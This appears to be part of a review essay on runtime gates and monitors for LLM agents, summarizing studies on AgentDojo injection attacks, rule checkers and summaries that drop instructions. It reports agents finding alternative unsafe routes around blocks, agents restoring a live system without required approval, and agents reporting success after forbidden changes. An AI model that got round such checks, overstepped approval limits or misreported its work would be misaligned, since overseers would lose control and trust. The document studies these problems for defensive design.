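A blocked agent continues, and its next proposal may depend on the refusal, whereas a stopped agent proposes nothing more. Suppose two assistants each propose a doubtful email and finish their task if the gate allows it. If the gate blocks it, one assistant gives up and the other rewrites the email and tries again. Recordings of the two assistants made without a gate would be identical, because neither was refused. Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings, even combined with the judge's scores, can always determine how much a gate will have to block.

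To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and again with each of two gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. The other gate's reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

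In a separate set of 389 matched episodes, Ray looked for attacks that succeeded under only one condition. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changed the agents' behaviour. Ordinary variation between runs might explain some of them. Either way, counting how many attacks in old recordings a gate would have blocked would overstate its benefit.

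Agents can also look for a way around a block. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports an experiment on customer-service tasks in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that this result comes from a single study and needs replication.

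### Gates that raised task success

Blocking doesn't always reduce useful work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's software carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbade it, so an agent could cancel an ineligible booking and report success. In 78 per cent of the failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

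Reddy and colleagues wrote four short programs that compared each proposed change with the airline's records. If a change broke a policy, the gate blocked it and returned the reason to the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the more capable GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

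Blocking forbidden changes served both safety and usefulness here, because a forbidden change also made the task fail. In one task, the customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. The gate checked the records instead of relying on what the customer said, and agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. The other configurations succeeded at most once in 16.

The gates varied greatly in quality. In an audit of individual rules, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were acceptable. Both gates were deterministic, so each always returned the same result for the same call, but the baggage rule was badly written, so its gate consistently repeated the same mistake.

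A correct block was not always enough either. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs. The explanations given with the refusals may have produced part of the overall gain, since the agent could use them to plan again. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

### Writing the rules

Designers can write such checks in an ordinary programming language or in one made for the purpose, such as AgentSpec, whose rules a program checks while an agent runs. Ray classes AgentSpec among systems that rely on exactly checkable rules, so it can enforce the safety properties its language can express. The daily cap and the revocation rule suit this approach, but the personal-data rule would still need a judge to supply one of the facts.

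Having a language model translate written policies into formal rules would save work, but the translation may change their meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary English into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. These figures may not carry over exactly to safety rules, but the danger is similar because a gate will enforce a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one.

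### Rules inferred from warnings

An agent can also work out rules from experience. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds with hidden dangers. After each step, the model received a single bit showing whether its action had been dangerous, but not why. After every few attempts, it reviewed the warnings and rewrote its own instructions.

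One grid contained a box that the agent could push but not pull. Pushing it down trapped it permanently in a corner, while pushing it sideways did no harm. The agent wrote that the box's cell was "directionally hazardous", meaning it was dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. A rule forbidding the cell would also have closed the safe route to the goal. The agent learned to distinguish the two directions from at most two rounds of attempts, without any description of the danger.

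An agent that reviewed only its reward learned the opposite lesson, never to move away from the goal, because the safe route took two more steps.

False warnings on half of all harmless steps lowered the safety score by only 15 per cent on average across five grids, but by 59 per cent in the worst one. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to be more harmful, because the agent gets no evidence of a danger that never triggers a warning.

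With this method, the agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it, so outside a simulation, an assistant might have to leak personal data before it learns not to. The rules also cover only dangers the agent has already met, and because they are instructions, the agent may fail to follow them. But people can read and correct the rules, and could then build the good ones into a gate.

### Instructions lost in a summary

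An instruction that exists only in the agent's working text can disappear. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software often replaces the text from the early part of a long task with a summary. The summary can describe the goal and progress accurately but omit what the agent must not do.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on simulated office and computer-administration tasks. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live system, then wait for the responsible person's approval. When the summary omitted the need for approval, the agents restored the old version themselves.

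Across four kinds of task, agents broke the rules in 87 per cent of runs when the summary omitted those rules, and in none when the summary kept them or the agents had the full text. Losing the rules, rather than the shortening itself, therefore caused the violations. Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately and chose tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 87 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary summaries cause this problem.

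In a larger experiment on six other kinds of task, agents that still had the full rules in view broke them in 9.3 per cent of runs in which a forbidden action was available. When the software offered no forbidden action, agents broke no rules, whether or not they still had them in view.

A gate has the same effect as removing the forbidden action, and its records do not depend on the agent's summary. If the assistant's summary omits that the user has revoked access, the assistant may try to send another email. A gate that stored the revocation separately will still block that email.
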